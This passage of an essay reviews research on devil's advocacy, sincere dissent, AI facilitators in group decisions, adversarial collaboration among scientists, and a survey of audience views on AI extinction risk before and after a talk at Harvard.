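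Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies from five decades. The experiments, mostly on students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case studies of working managers favoured dialectical inquiry. Experiments are usually better evidence of which technique causes an improvement, but students' careers don't depend on the plan being criticised.

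Schwenk's result and Nemeth's are compatible. Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having no dissent, and a devil's advocate can help simply by mentioning something the group has overlooked. Nemeth gave both kinds of dissenter the same arguments, so her comparison isolates the effect of sincerity.

Later experiments used real disagreement instead of scripts. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three whose members initially agreed or disagreed, with or without a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups looking only for information that supported their favourite option. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups were less prone to keep putting money into a losing project when their members had disagreed beforehand and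 one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore be most useful in a group that already contains some real disagreement.

This research supports the AI essay contests in one respect, since entrants chose their own targets and presumably meant most of what they wrote. It suggests more caution about asking a worried employee to argue the skeptics' case for an afternoon. Commissioned reviewers are somewhere in between. Open Philanthropy asked Carlsmith's reviewers for their own views rather than assigning them a side, so they were closer to Nemeth's sincere dissenter than to her advocate who happened to agree with the assigned position.

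But Nemeth's participants faced an unfamiliar objection to an opinion they had only just formed. None of these experiments tested people like the regular users of an AI safety forum, who have known for years that sincere skeptics exist, and many of whom have already decided what is wrong with the skeptics' arguments.

### AI in the dissenting role

There are reasons to expect an AI devil's advocate to do better than a person, though it should achieve little if dissent has to be sincere to work. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often argue poorly for views they don't hold, and that constantly playing the antagonist strains relations with colleagues. It cites an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate could improve a group's decisions under the right conditions.

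The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 138 groups of three strangers tried to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Every member saw the same four ratings of each candidate, plus two that nobody else in the group had. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling these private ratings. Two-thirds of the groups had an AI facilitator, which did not know who the best candidate was. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly.

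All three members chose correctly in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%) and in 52 of the 92 groups with it (56.5%). Córdova and colleagues did not test the three interventions separately, so it is unclear how much the devil's advocate contributed to the improvement. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an earlier, larger experiment in which 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

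Some of the gain in the newer experiment may have come from more groups reaching agreement. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with AI. When the AI messaged each member privately, the groups did not share significantly more private information about the best candidate, yet they were right just as often. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the AI may have helped these groups turn what they already knew into a unanimous vote. That helps when there is a right answer and somebody in the group has enough information to find it, but in an argument over forecasts for 2100, a facilitator that is good at producing agreement could just as easily lead everyone to the wrong number.

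The groups in Córdova and colleagues' study also began with disagreement, because each member's ratings pointed to a different candidate. An insular group has a harder task because its members begin with a shared favourite. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups with a similar task and found that groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member had initially preferred the right candidate. Córdova and colleagues leave groups with a shared favourite to future research, though studying them would be most informative for AI risk communities.

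An AI could also speak for people who are afraid to disagree. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who held a different view. When the AI produced its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another condition, the junior could also privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. These juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied.

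Many junior people in AI safety depend on a few funders, so they might like a way to disguise their objections. The experiment suggests that a disguise may bring out more dissent without making dissenters feel more secure. But its junior participants were randomly assigned low status for a single session and had no grant to lose, and people with more at stake might value the disguise more.

### Scientists who work with their rivals

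The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did the most to promote adversarial collaboration, though he was not the first to try it. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had published conflicting results on whether people work harder towards goals they help to set, and in the 1980s they designed joint experiments to find out why their results differed. Kahneman worked with critics on several studies from the late 1990s onwards. In 2003 he argued that the method would bring research closer to the ideal of "science as a cumulative social product."

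Adversarial collaboration was still rare nearly two decades later. When Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark searched for completed projects in 2022 for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, they found only 18 whose participants they could contact. They wrote to 87 people, and 29 replied, including three who had been neutral arbiters. The respondents had worked on 13 of the projects. About 34% of them described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave an answer that Isch and his colleagues classed as complicated. In a typical complicated answer, a scholar had learned when their own theory held and when their rival's did.

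Most respondents found the work harder than an ordinary project of similar scope. Conflict was rare and usually minor, and nobody thought the resulting research was worse than their other work. Of the 29 respondents, 27 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. They advised choosing the opponent carefully, appointing an arbiter both sides trust, and writing down predictions and methods before collecting data.

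Everyone who answered the survey had finished a project or nearly finished one, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The search found one pair of camps that had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody from either camp replied. The 34% who changed their minds were about ten people. If a hypothetical 29 more scholars had started such projects and quit without changing their minds, the share would fall to 17%. Nobody can know how many actually quit, because failed collaborations are rarely recorded.

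No respondent said that the results favoured the other side, which is hard to explain if everyone was judging fairly. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. Perhaps the losers didn't answer, or few of the experiments had a clear loser. People may also have defended their theories after the experiment much as they had before it.

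Tetlock and Clark were not neutral about the method either, since they founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helps rival scholars work together (Clark and Ferguson, *Adversarial Collaborations*). They acknowledge the limits of their sample, however, and would like future studies to record beliefs before and after each project instead of relying on memory. FRI did this in its 2023 project on AI risk.

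### A joint experiment on political rigidity

In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on who holds political beliefs most rigidly, which psychologists have debated for decades. One camp thinks conservatives do, another thinks left and right are about equally rigid, and a third thinks people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. The team included scholars who had published in support of each view.

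The team first listed 44 ways in which researchers had measured rigidity, and struck out those that any member considered flawed or biased. The only one left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. The team then tested possible statements and sources on about 2,000 people, so that neither side would find the material easier to accept. For example, some participants saw the claim that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors. They rated the claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence for it and rated it again. A moderator with no published stake in the dispute analysed the data.

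Across two studies with 6,181 participants, conservatives moved slightly less than liberals, by an average of 17.7 points compared with 20.4 in the first study and 12.8 compared with 14.7 in the second. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less than moderates. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who differed by a typical amount (one standard deviation) in ideology or extremity had shifts that differed by about 1.5 points or less.

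The rivals agreed on these numbers but not on what they meant. Bowes and colleagues write that some scholars will see a small but consistent difference that supports the idea that conservatives are more rigid, while others will see a difference too small to matter and take it as support for symmetry. The team had deliberately not agreed in advance how large a difference would have to be to count, partly because any cut-off seemed arbitrary, so each camp could keep its theory. The experiment did rule out a large gap between left and right and a large effect of extremism. The team concluded that researchers should stop asking who is more rigid and study when ideology matters.

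A dispute about visual perception ended in more agreement. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The rival camps in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when the group is also a minority where the participants live. Language models drafted the joint experiments, and the researchers refined them. The final experiments varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. The overestimate was larger when the minority in the pictures was also a local minority, which brought the camps closer together. Having a clear yes-or-no question may have mattered more than the AI.

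No such experiment can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Bowes and colleagues could measure thousands of people and repeat the study within a few months, but there is only one future to observe, and if the worried side is right, there may be no survivors to report the outcome. Researchers can run experiments on smaller questions, but in FRI's project even the best of these were expected to narrow a typical pair's disagreement only slightly.

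The way Bowes and colleagues chose their measure would still work for AI. Optimists and pessimists could list the existing tests of dangerous capabilities, let either side strike out any test it distrusts, and see what is left. They should also write down beforehand what result would count as a surprise, which Bowes and colleagues didn't do. The vetoes may leave only a test too narrow to represent what people are arguing about. If no test survived, the list of objections would still show where the two sides' ideas of danger differ.

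### The Harvard survey

Rival scientists, like many people who argue about AI risk, have usually studied their subject for years. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a more mixed audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI, the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

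About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Between the two surveys, 29 people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which exaggerates the change because a median can jump a whole range when only a few people move.

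The shift depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the subject. (One person who had known nothing at all is not in the table.)

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
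| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' row rests on two people who lowered their estimates, so it shows little more than that the event didn't make experts more worried. The rest of the pattern fits the idea that people change their estimates mainly when they hear arguments that are new to them. But the survey asked about prior familiarity only afterwards, and people the talk had just persuaded might have decided in hindsight that they hadn't known much.

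Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely if upward shifts were more common than downward ones as if the two were equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't identify the cause, and the study had no control group. Although the survey was anonymous, people may have given higher answers because those seemed to be expected after an hour in that room. The audience had also chosen to attend, and 93% of the participants already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so group polarization may have contributed too. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

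Kestin raised objections on other people's behalf and Soares answered them, so the conversation was not a debate, though they call it "two-sided". If Nemeth is right about borrowed objections, Kestin's objections may have helped make the audience surer of what it already thought. Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but without a second event featuring a real skeptic, one can't tell whether the format contributed.

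The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change what newcomers say about AI risk, at least immediately afterwards. For people who already belong to an AI risk community, the more relevant result is that three-quarters of those who knew a great deal did not change their position. The organisers could easily learn more from the next event of this kind by randomly assigning the audience to two rooms, with Soares speaking in one and a committed skeptic in the other, surveying everyone, and then having the speakers swap rooms. If newcomers followed whichever speaker they heard first, the Harvard result would be evidence that a good talk can persuade people, but hardly any evidence about AI.
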